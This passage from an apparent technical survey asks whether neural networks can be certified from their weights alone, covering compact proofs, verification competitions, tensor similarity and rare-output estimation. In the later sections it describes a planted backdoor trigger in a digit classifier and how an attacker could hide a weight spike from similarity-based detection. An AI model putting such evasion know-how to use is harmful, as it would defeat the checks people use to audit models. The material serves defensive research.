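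The speed of industrial solvers shows only that hard problems can have large families of easy instances. Chip designers build circuits out of modules and often want them to be checkable. Gradient descent doesn't optimize for checkability, and a dense weight matrix connects every input to every output. The interaction matrix that Pearce and colleagues examined, with two large eigenvalues and hundreds of small ones, may combine an easy structured part with a bulk that looks more like a random formula. Finding out how often the easy part dominates requires experiments on trained networks.

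### Small random perturbations

Smoothed analysis gives a theoretical reason to expect easy instances. Spielman and Teng introduced it in 2001 to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice even though it is slow in the worst case. An adversary chooses the input, and then a little random noise is added to it. If the algorithm is fast on average over the noise, whatever input the adversary chose, then the inputs that make it slow must be isolated.

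Bhaskara, Charikar, Moitra and Vijayaraghavan applied this idea to tensor decomposition in 2014. Decomposing a tensor into as few components as possible is NP-hard in general. They showed that after a small random perturbation of the components, a polynomial-time algorithm very likely recovers them. The number of components can be at most about half the dimension for order-three tensors and half the square of the dimension for order-five tensors.

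The basic method takes two random weighted combinations, A and B, of the tensor's slices. Both are built from the same components with different coefficients, so the eigenvectors of AB⁻¹ give the components' directions. If A and B are not invertible, a similar calculation works. The method fails when the directions are nearly linearly dependent, which random perturbation makes unlikely.

Training involves randomness in the initial weights and the order of the examples. But this randomness passes through millions of correlated updates, so the final weights aren't arbitrary values plus independent noise. Someone could add such noise after training and use the perturbed network, probably with little loss of accuracy.

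Even then, decomposition would not give a certificate. A bilinear layer already comes with a list of its components, one per hidden unit, and so does the layer that Hillar and Lim build from a graph. The hard part is working out how large the sum of those components can be on a single input. Ordinary hidden layers also have more units than inputs, which exceeds the limit for order three.

Perturbation destroys Hillar and Lim's encoding, because even a slight change to the weights can hide the tiny difference in norm that indicates the size of a large clique. This removes a proof of hardness, but it doesn't provide an algorithm for certifying the weights.

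If the n^(3/4) barrier for random tensors is real, adding independent noise to a tensor's entries can't make tight certification easy in general. A smoothed guarantee has to hold for every starting tensor, including the all-zero tensor. Adding noise to the all-zero tensor gives the random tensor in the table, which has a true norm of at most about 0.68 and a sum-of-squares bound of order 1.

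## What has been proved about trained networks from their weights so far?

A few groups have proved bounds for particular trained networks. These proofs test the argument against weight-only certification more directly than theorems about random or hand-built weights can. Some rely on an explanation of how the network solves its task. Others come from general-purpose software, which needs no such explanation but proves bounds only for inputs close to a given one.

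### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention head, no feedforward layer and about 8,300 weights. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and the networks get 99.92% of them right on average. Because the number of inputs is finite, running a network on all of them proves its accuracy. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64.

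The networks solve the task with an attention head whose score for each number rises steadily with the number's size, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one. The head copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates. The matrix of scores is very close to rank one, since its largest singular value is about 620 times the second.

A much shorter proof needs only part of this explanation. The head outputs an attention-weighted average of the contributions from the numbers in the list, so a mixture of smaller numbers can do no more harm than copies of the single most harmful one. The proof therefore only has to check lists that contain the largest number, the last number (where the network gives its answer) and copies of at most one other. For v possible values and lists of length k, the computation grows as v³k² instead of v^(k+1).

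Proofs that need even less computation bound parts of the network separately and assume that the parts combine in the worst possible way, instead of going through all combinations of three numbers. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
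| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check pairs and bound the rest | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores to low rank | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Also avoid multiplying out the score matrix | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

These are bounds on average accuracy over a finite set of equally weighted lists. A proved accuracy of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 lists on which the network might be wrong, and a single one of those lists could trigger a backdoor.

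Most of the drop from 2⁴⁷ operations to 2²⁵ comes from the averaging argument, which applies to every transformer with this architecture, whatever its weights. The weights determine how good the resulting accuracy bound is. Using the full mechanism reduces the number of operations by at most another factor of 16 and lowers the proved accuracy from 95.3% to 70.2%.

Understanding how a network works does tighten the bounds from proofs that need little compute. One trick uses the fact that some parts of the network hardly depend on one of their inputs. Without this trick, the 70.2% bound falls to 34.9% for about the same compute. Gross and colleagues also found better bounds for networks whose score matrix was closer to rank one, even when the proofs were the same length.

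The three-number proof also works for longer lists. In under two minutes, it proves an average accuracy of 94.1% for lists of five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty. Running a network on every list of twenty would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. An exponentially large input set therefore doesn't always require an exponentially long proof. For v = 50,000 possible values and lists of length k = 1,000, v³k² is only about 10²⁰, far below the roughly 3 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3. But the formula holds only for transformers with one attention layer and nothing else.

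### Why small errors add up

The proofs that need the least computation split the matrix of attention scores into a simple part and a remainder. The remainder, a product of four matrices that look like noise, can change the comparison between two numbers by at most the largest difference between two entries in the same row. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, this difference is just under 1.85, while increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7 on the same scale.

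| Method | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and compare entries | 1.85 (exact) |
| Multiply the matrices and take the largest singular value | 10.7 |
| Multiply the four largest singular values | 43 |
| Multiply the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 |

The scores of 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so a bound of 2,732 is too loose to prove which number gets more attention. With a bound of 43, the proof cannot rule out that the network confuses numbers up to six apart.

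The bound of 43 is about 23 times too high. Using a singular value instead of comparing entries accounts for a factor of nearly 6. Bounding the four matrices separately accounts for another factor of 4, because their worst cases don't coincide, as with stacked layers. A method that works with the entries lowers the bound to 5.67 without multiplying out all four matrices, but it gives 97 when applied to each matrix separately.

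None of this is a complexity barrier, because multiplying the four matrices exactly takes about 260,000 multiplications, fewer than any proof in the first table needs. Gross and colleagues avoid this step because they use the length of a proof to measure understanding, and multiplying everything out doesn't explain why the errors stay small. They suspect there is often no short explanation. In a deeper network, nonlinear functions come between the matrices, so they can't be multiplied together exactly, and the same looseness could become a serious obstacle.

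### Modular addition and permutations

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to ReLU units. Their networks add two numbers modulo 59, so sums wrap around to zero at 59, and there are 3,481 possible inputs. The attention is fixed, and a layer of 512 ReLU units provides the nonlinearity.

Most units receive something close to a cosine wave in a + b, where a and b are the numbers to add. Each unit has one of a few frequencies k and its own phase φ. Its effect on the score of a possible answer c is another cosine wave, with phase 2φ. Adding up the units is like adding up thin rectangles under a curve. Apart from a factor that does not depend on c, the sum approximates

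∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

This explanation leads to a proof that takes time proportional to the number of units plus the number of possible answers. The slope of the curve is never more than 2, which limits the error of each rectangle. Adding up these limits gives a bound that holds for all a, b and c. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the proved bound on the error is between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the true error is between 3% and 5%.

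The bound covers every input, but only the nonlinear part of one layer, so it does not prove that the network's answers are correct. It is loose because it adds the rectangles' errors as if they all had the same sign. Regions with too much area often lie next to regions with too little, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate the resulting cancellation efficiently. A computer can check all 3,481 inputs almost instantly, so here too loose bounding limited the result.

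In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved bounds on the accuracy of whole networks. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

The proof first uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network. This version is symmetric, so the correct answer leads the others by the same amount on every input, and one run is enough to find that lead. The proof then bounds how far the real network's outputs can be from the idealised ones. Whenever the lead is larger than this bound, the real network must be right. The proof therefore treats a complete trained network as a structured part plus a remainder.

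The proof takes 0.75 seconds on average, while running the network on every input takes 2.20 seconds. The advantage grows with the size of the group, because for a group with g elements the proof's work grows as g², while the work of running every input grows as g³. The proved accuracy is at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but zero for about half. When Wu and colleagues examined the networks directly, they found that another 45 did not fit the explanation. The remaining 55 have an average proved accuracy of 91.7% and account for nearly all of the overall average of 50.4%.

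An earlier explanation of the same networks gave a bound of zero every time. Experiments that altered the networks' internal values had seemed to support this explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network that the explanation could not describe. A good bound is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than these experiments are. A bound of zero is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be partly right and the proof too loose to show it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess explanations that researchers found by other methods.

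Theorems that cover only idealised networks are easier to prove. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) shows that three idealised designs for modular addition almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the hidden layer grows without limit. Applying this result to a trained network would still require a bound on the distance between the network and the ideal, and proofs for real networks lose most of their tightness at that step.

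### Proofs in a small region

Verification software tries either to prove that a network has a property for every input in a region or to find a counterexample. The region is typically a box of small pixel changes around one image.

The leading program, α,β-CROWN, encloses each nonlinear function between straight lines. If a ReLU unit's input x is between −1 and 1, its output is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least αx, for any α from 0 to 1. The program combines these lines across the layers into a bound on the network's output and adjusts the α values to tighten it. If the bound is still too loose, the program considers the cases where a unit is active and where it is inactive separately.

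A unit that stays active, or inactive, throughout the region needs no approximation. If u units can switch, there are at most 2^u cases to check. The difficulty therefore depends heavily on the size of the region, and a large network can be easier to verify in a tiny region than a small network in a large region.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN came first, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. Eleven teams took part, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The benchmarks range from small controllers to image classifiers and a vision transformer, and the time limits for all the instances in a benchmark add up to at most six hours. The best program on each benchmark gets 100 points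 however many instances it solves, so the ranking doesn't show what share of the problems the programs can solve.

The 2026 rules also deal with rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints slightly, so one program could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. The input must now meet its constraints exactly. A counterexample whose output misses its constraints by up to 10⁻⁴ still earns points, but it cannot overturn another program's proof.

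The size of the region matters just as much for polynomial networks. The 2022 branch-and-bound method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues first computes a lower bound on the lead of one class over another. For one bilinear layer with n inputs that can each change by ε, this bound is too low by at most λnε², where −λ is the most negative eigenvalue of the corresponding interaction matrix. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, nε² is about 0.08 when ε = 0.01 but 784 when ε = 1. The method may therefore not need to split the smaller region at all, but may need to split the larger one many times. The general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN now supports transformers, whose attention scores also multiply pairs of computed numbers.

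### Circuits with a guarantee

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the program α,β-CROWN to find circuits that provably agree with the full network. They place a copy of the candidate circuit next to the network, give both the same input and use the program to bound the difference between their outputs. The search starts with the whole network and deletes components one at a time, each only if the program can prove that the outputs stay close throughout small boxes around three test images. The usual search checks only the images themselves.

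| Network | Components | Largest pixel change | Usual circuits that pass | Average size, usual and certified | Time for certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

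The usual search takes about 0.3 seconds or less, but most of its circuits fail somewhere in the boxes. The percentages exclude the 1 to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time, so these are real failures rather than missing proofs. Adding a few components is enough to get a guarantee.

The guarantee is very local. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a box that lets each pixel change by up to 0.01 contains at most 10⁻¹³³² of all possible MNIST-sized images. The circuits also grow with the boxes. When pixels can change by up to 0.05, the average certified MNIST circuit has almost 29 of the network's 34 neurons, so it simplifies the network very little.

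Time limits may partly explain this growth. The search at 0.05 takes 1,700 seconds, or 50 seconds for each neuron it tries to delete, and Hadad and colleagues allow 45 seconds of splitting per attempt. Many attempts therefore probably ran out of time, and the search can't justify deleting a neuron if the attempt doesn't finish. The network may need those extra neurons, or the verifier may have failed to prove that it doesn't. A loose first bound leads to more splitting, so an attempt can run out of time because the instance is truly hard or because an easy instance started with a poor bound.

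Hadad and colleagues also proved that some circuits were as small as possible, although finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard in general. They used a stricter definition of agreement, chosen so that adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. They looked for groups of up to three components whose joint removal breaks the agreement. Every valid circuit must contain at least one component from each such group, which gives a lower limit on its size. In tests on 50 MNIST images, some circuits matched this limit exactly. The smallest circuit could therefore be found for at least some trained networks, though a network with 34 neurons has only 2³⁴ possible circuits.

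*Certified Circuits* offers a different kind of guarantee for much larger models, including GPT-2 Small. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run a circuit search on many random subsets of a dataset and keep the components it selects consistently. They can guarantee, with high statistical confidence, that changing a few examples in the dataset would not change the decisions about those components. The method scales because it does not need to bound the network's output.

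### Training networks to be verifiable

One can also train the network so that bounds that are quick to compute work well, instead of looking for better bounds. Certified training computes a bound on the worst loss in a box around each training image and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. The resulting network is much easier to verify than an ordinary one, but usually less accurate.

On CIFAR-10, networks trained with methods published by 2024 classified about 80% of test images correctly when trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255, and a little over 50% when trained for changes of up to 8/255. The methods could prove that the label was correct for every allowed change on about 63% and 35% of the images, respectively. Ordinary training reaches about 95% accuracy, but the same fast bounds prove almost nothing about the resulting networks. Robustness itself accounts for only part of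 the lost accuracy, since adversarial training, which trains on attacked images without proving anything, keeps accuracy above 80% at 8/255.

The transformers that find the largest number and the networks that combine permutations lost no accuracy, because researchers trained them in the ordinary way and wrote the proofs afterwards. But researchers could find explanations good enough for a proof because a short formula solves each of those tasks exactly, and nobody has a comparable formula for recognising a bird in a photograph.

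## Is a bound over a distribution of inputs easier, and is it enough?

According to the distribution reply, a bound on an average or a probability may be enough. For polynomial networks with Gaussian inputs, the average can be easy to compute even when finding the maximum is NP-hard.

### Why averages are easier than maxima

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A polynomial is a sum of products of inputs, so its average follows from the average of each product. But the maximum of a sum can be smaller than the sum of the maxima, because the terms can peak at different inputs. In the small layer from the first section, the two outputs peak at different inputs, so finding the longest output meant searching over an angle.

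Isserlis' theorem gives the average of any product of independent standard normal inputs. The average is the number of ways to divide the product's factors into pairs so that both members of each pair are the same input. The four factors of x₁⁴ can be paired in three ways, those of x₁²x₂² in one way, and those of x₁³x₂ in none, so the averages are 3, 1 and 0. The square of y₁ = 3x₁² + x₂² is 9x₁⁴ + 6x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴, so its average is 27 + 6 + 3 = 36, and the root-mean-square value of y₁ is 6.

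Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues derive a formula for any degree. Let A and B be the symmetric weight tensors of two networks of degree n, and let τ be the operation that sets two input indices equal and sums over them. The average inner product of the two networks' outputs is then

Σₘ cₘ ⟨τᵐA, τᵐB⟩, where cₘ = [n!/((n − 2m)! m! 2ᵐ)]² (n − 2m)!

and m runs from 0 to n/2, rounded down. Here m counts the pairs that lie entirely within A, which must equal the number within B. For a bilinear layer compared with itself, the term with m = 1 is the diagonal correction from the first section. Each output contributes the square of the sum of its interaction matrix's diagonal entries.

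Averages also become hard to compute if the degree can grow. A network can have one input for each edge of a graph, add up the inputs of the edges that meet at each vertex, and multiply the sums for all the vertices. Each term in the expanded product comes from choosing one edge at every vertex, and its average is nonzero only if every chosen edge was chosen at both ends. The average of the product is therefore the number of ways to divide the vertices into pairs joined by an edge, which is as hard to compute as the number of solutions of a logical formula. Ten bilinear layers can multiply 1,024 such sums, because each layer halves the number of factors. Averages can be computed in polynomial time only when the number of layers is fixed.

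### Comparing two networks through their weights

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use these inner products to define tensor similarity, the cosine of the angle between two networks' weight tensors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the cosine equals 1 only when one tensor is a positive multiple of the other. In that case, one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's on every input.

For a deep stack, they work through the layers with a matrix G. Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product between output i of the first network and output j of the second, up to the current layer. G starts as the identity. If a hidden unit in the first network's next layer multiplies w·y by v·y, and one in the second network's multiplies w′·y by v′·y, their inner product is

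(wᵀGw′)(vᵀGv′) + (wᵀGv′)(vᵀGw′).

The mixing matrices combine these numbers into the next G. The sum of the diagonal entries of the final G is the inner product of the two networks. Each layer takes only a few matrix multiplications.

This recursion does not quite compute the Gaussian average because it leaves out the terms with m above 0. For the small layer, it gives 36 instead of the correct mean squared output length of 52. It also makes each layer's tensor symmetric separately, so it can miss that two deep networks compute the same function. For example, one network can compute x₁² and x₂² and multiply them, while another computes x₁x₂ and squares it. Both output x₁²x₂², but the recursion gives them a similarity of 0 because x₁² and x₂² each have inner product zero with x₁x₂. A similarity of 1 still proves that two networks are proportional, but for deep networks a lower similarity does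 not prove that they differ.

To test whether the measure detects a backdoor, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on photographs of house numbers. They then added a small black diamond to 10% of the images, relabelled those images as 9, and continued training. The network classified 96% of the marked images as 9, while its test accuracy on clean images stayed at 81%. The table shows how sharply each measure separates the checkpoints (saved copies of the network) before the change from those after it, calculated as the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

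| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between the raw weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, class 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last measure works best but requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity needs no images, but it needs a copy of the network from before the attack. Harmless changes also affect it. In another experiment, removing the digit 9 from the training data and later restoring it changed the similarity for class 9 just as visibly.

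The other experiments use tensor similarity to track training. In a network learning addition modulo 113, it showed that the weights were still reorganising after validation accuracy had jumped to nearly perfect. In a two-layer attention-only language model with 2.9 million parameters, it divided 101 checkpoints into clear stages, while the other measures mostly separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

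### From an average to a probability

Let s be the root-mean-square value of an output f. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability that |f| exceeds t·s to 1/t², whatever the distribution. For polynomials of Gaussian inputs, hypercontractivity can improve on this. It is a theorem that limits the higher moments of a polynomial of degree d. For any q ≥ 2,

(average of |f|^q)^(1/q) ≤ (q − 1)^(d/2) · s.

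By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. Applying this to |f|^q gives

P(|f| > t·s) ≤ ((q − 1)^(d/2)/t)^q.

This holds for every q ≥ 2, so one can choose the q that gives the smallest bound. The results for t = 100 are as follows.

| Bilinear layers | Degree | Best q | Bound on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 37 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
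| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 10⁻⁴ |

For one layer, this guarantee is strong. The output y₁ has s = 6, so it exceeds 600 with probability below 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. But at q = 2 the bound is Chebyshev's inequality, and hypercontractivity improves on it only when t is larger than e^d, which is about 7.4 for one layer, 55 for two, 2,981 for three and 8.9 million for four.

The bound's weakness at high degree is mostly unavoidable. The polynomial x₁¹⁶ has an s of about 4.4 × 10⁸, and it exceeds 100s when |x₁| is above about 4.6, which happens about four times in a million. No bound on the probability of exceeding 100s can be lower than that if it holds for all polynomials of degree 16. The bound also requires the true s, including the terms that the recursion omits. In a four-layer stack, the square of one output has 32 factors, which can be paired in about 1.9 × 10¹⁷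 ways, so an exact calculation needs a shortcut.

The same average also gives a worst-case bound. If every term of f has degree d, then s² is at least d! times the squared Frobenius norm, so f is at most s/√(d!) on unit inputs. A Gaussian input with 512 coordinates has a length of about √512, or 22.6. On inputs of that length, a quadratic output is at most 362s. Requiring the bound to hold for nearly every Gaussian input, instead of every input of that length, lowers it from 362s to 100s or less. At degree 16 the worst-case bound is about 10¹⁵s, so allowing the bound to fail with probability 10⁻⁴ lowers it far more.

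### What an average misses

Suppose a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has a noise-like weight tensor T with a Frobenius norm of 100. On a random unit input, its output has a typical length of about 0.28. Adding a spike 5(v·x)² along one output direction, where v is a unit vector and the spike is orthogonal to T, raises the Frobenius norm to √(100² + 5²), or about 100.12. The cosine similarity between the old and new tensors is then 100/100.12, or about 0.9988. But on the input v, the spike changes the output by 5, about 18 times the typical output length.

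Gaussian inputs almost never reveal the spike. For an input of length 22.6, the spike is largest when the input points along v, but the component of a Gaussian input along v is typically about 1. The probability that the spike reaches even half that size is about 10⁻⁵⁷.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted their backdoor by ordinary training and did not try to hide it from tensor similarity. Someone who edited the weights directly could aim for a change more like the spike. The spectral norm of the difference between the two tensors would reveal it immediately, since it is 5, but that norm is NP-hard to compute in general. (For a pure spike it is easy, because the difference has rank one. An attacker could hide the spike in other small changes.)

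A probability bound gives less protection the further the inputs in use can depart from the assumed distribution. If failures have probability at most p under the assumed distribution, and no input is more than M times as likely in use, then the failure probability in use is at most Mp. With p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, this is below 10⁻¹⁰ even if M is 1,000,000. But an attacker can choose one input and submit it every time. There are about 7 × 10⁴⁶ sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 48,262. Under a uniform distribution over these sequences, p would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷ to rule out failure on any of them, and a bound that small would be a worst-case proof.

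### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Photographs and sentences don't follow a Gaussian distribution. A linear map turns any Gaussian distribution with a known covariance into the standard one, so correlations between inputs can be handled. For other distributions, the average of a polynomial still depends only on the moments, meaning the averages of products of inputs. But computing the mean square of a quadratic output requires all the fourth moments, and images with 784 pixels have about 16 billion of them. Using moments estimated from a dataset gives exactly the same result as running the network on that dataset and averaging, so it has no advantage over sampling.

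The Gaussian tail bound can fail when the inputs are not Gaussian. Suppose one input is 1 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise, and the output is 1,000 times that input. Then s = 1, and the output reaches 1,000s with probability 10⁻⁶. Hypercontractivity for Gaussian inputs would put this probability below 10⁻¹⁵⁰ for an output of degree one. Chebyshev's inequality still holds and gives exactly 10⁻⁶. A rare trigger behaves like this input, so the Gaussian bound is least reliable for the failures that matter most.

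Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how well tensor similarity predicts the similarity of outputs on other distributions. They trained small one-layer networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions, including uniform, two-peaked and correlated ones. The correlation between the two measures was above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions. It was 0.61 for the ninth, in which the fourth number was always −10. That number was almost never the second-largest, so many weights had little effect on the answer but still contributed to the tensor.

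This is good evidence that the measure is useful for comparing networks, at least with four inputs. It provides little evidence about tails, because two networks can have nearly the same average behaviour but differ greatly on rare inputs.

### Estimating averages in ordinary networks

A network with ReLU units isn't a polynomial, so Isserlis' theorem doesn't apply directly. The usual way to estimate its average output is to run it on random inputs. Sampling can also bound the probability of failure. If a million random inputs produce no failure, that probability is below three in a million with 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁹ this way would take about three billion runs.

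Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, want to do better than sampling by using the weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples in total, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples.

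ARC's researchers conjecture that every architecture has an estimator that reasons deductively from the weights and a short explanation of their structure, and is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. They call this the matching sampling principle. They have no formal definition of "deductively", but the estimator must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, if the network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs out of 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the estimator has no explanation for this, it should estimate an average output of 100/2ⁿ instead of 1.

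The clearest success is for networks before training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The algorithm describes each layer's activations by their cumulants and calculates how the next layer changes them. The first two orders of cumulants are the means and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. In a wide random network the higher orders are small, so the algorithm can ignore all but the first few orders.

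For a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the algorithm provably reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time n/ε², where n is the width and ε² is at most of order 1/n². Sampling takes n²/ε². In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight layers, the algorithms began to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has optimised them for the hardware.

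The advantage is greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function of a four-layer network with a test for whether its input exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. The algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%, using as much computation as it takes to run 5,695 samples. Sampling with the same amount of computation would usually find no examples.

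These are estimates, not certificates. The theorem bounds their error on average over random weights, a different distribution from the one over inputs, so the estimate for a particular network can be wrong with no sign that it is.

Training also breaks the assumption that high-order cumulants are small. Suppose a and b are independent random signs and a hidden unit computes c = ab. All three have mean zero and each pair is uncorrelated, so an estimate based on means and covariances gives 0 for the average of abc, even though abc is always 1. A trained network may contain many such relationships, while in a wide random network they are mostly weak. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made partial progress on networks with a very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer is trained, but the largest cumulants can be of high order there too. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations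 of random products* describes methods that match sampling on several random problems outside neural networks, including counting the solutions of random 3-SAT formulas.

Cryptography is also an obstacle. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that most cryptographers think any program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, analysing them would be hopeless. ARC's researchers therefore plan to watch the network during training and record its structure as it forms. This requires the training history, so it would no longer certify the network from its final weights alone.

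For real data, the same essay proposes fitting a distribution to sampled inputs and computing the average over that distribution from the weights. For example, if the inputs are known to be normally distributed with an unknown mean, the samples are needed only to estimate the mean. ARC's researchers have done little concrete work on this so far. The estimates would also rest on heuristic assumptions, such as independence, that may be unproven.

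### Rare outputs of language models

Accurately estimating the probability of a rare event can be as hard as finding a worst-case answer. Suppose a network reads n random bits and outputs 1 exactly when they satisfy a given logical formula. Its average output is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. Sampling easily estimates this average to within 0.01. But an estimate with a relative error below 100% is zero exactly when the formula has no solution, so computing such an estimate for every network is NP-hard. Averaging over a distribution of inputs therefore makes a question easier when an absolute error is acceptable, but not necessarily when the event is rare and its probability matters.

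Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a particular rare token is a model's top choice. They used trained transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial distributions of text. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution, then chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only 65,536 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

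Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, samples them more often, and corrects for the change in frequency. Activation extrapolation instead fits a distribution to the model's activations. The main version splits each activation vector into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder, and treats the two as independent. Pairing every sample's part along that direction with every sample's remainder turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better overall. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling must find an actual bad input, which may be as hard as finding an adversarial attack.

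Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both importance sampling and extrapolation. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no example and returns zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate because its two parts are uncorrelated but not independent, and because language-model activations have heavy tails. They also object that Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust the estimates before scoring them, since those probabilities would be unknown in a real application.

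Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with probability 10⁻⁶ can be split into six steps, each with probability 1/10. The method starts with a population of activation vectors, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. It had less bias than extrapolation and did better in the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate.

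An auditor who wants to avoid missing a danger may prefer a method that tends to overestimate, but that tendency doesn't make its output an upper bound. Parulekar and Liu's method doesn't guarantee an upper bound either, because it samples from a fitted distribution of activations that may differ from the real one. All these methods also run the model, so they show what is possible with access to both weights and behaviour.

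### Guarantees for every realistic input

Another way to use a distribution is to guarantee a result for every input except those that would never occur, such as random static for a digit classifier. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) proves that this does not remove worst-case hardness and can add to it. The paper studies explanations of a single prediction, such as the smallest set of features that someone could change to alter the prediction. It uses a second model, the detector, to identify realistic inputs.

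Under mild conditions, explaining a model on realistic inputs is at least as hard as explaining the detector that decides which inputs are realistic. Suppose we want to explain a model g at an input x. We choose a classifier that recognises only x, so that any change to x alters its prediction, and a detector that accepts an input exactly when g's prediction for it differs from g's prediction for x. The changes that alter the classifier's prediction on accepted inputs are then exactly the changes that alter g's prediction.

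The detector may need to be much more complex than the classifier, because recognising every realistic image is harder than telling a 0 from a 1. For a linear classifier with yes-or-no features, finding the smallest change that alters a prediction takes polynomial time without a detector, but is NP-complete when the detector is a neural network. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction also takes polynomial time without a detector, but with a neural network detector it becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The class Σ₂ᵖ also contains the global circuit problem.

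Even a linear detector makes the smallest-change problem NP-complete. Suppose each feature adds a whole number to a total. The classifier changes its answer when the total is at least 1,000, and the detector accepts only totals of at most 1,000. An accepted input that changes the answer must have a total of exactly 1,000, so finding one means solving a subset-sum problem. Either condition alone is easy to satisfy, so the difficulty comes from requiring both.

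Amir and colleagues consider only the worst case over models and detectors, and their detector gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a probability. Their theorems therefore don't conflict with the easy Gaussian averages, which allow rare exceptions. For certification, the shape of the realistic region matters, just as the choice between a ball and a box does. A region that follows real images closely could make even one bilinear output hard to bound.
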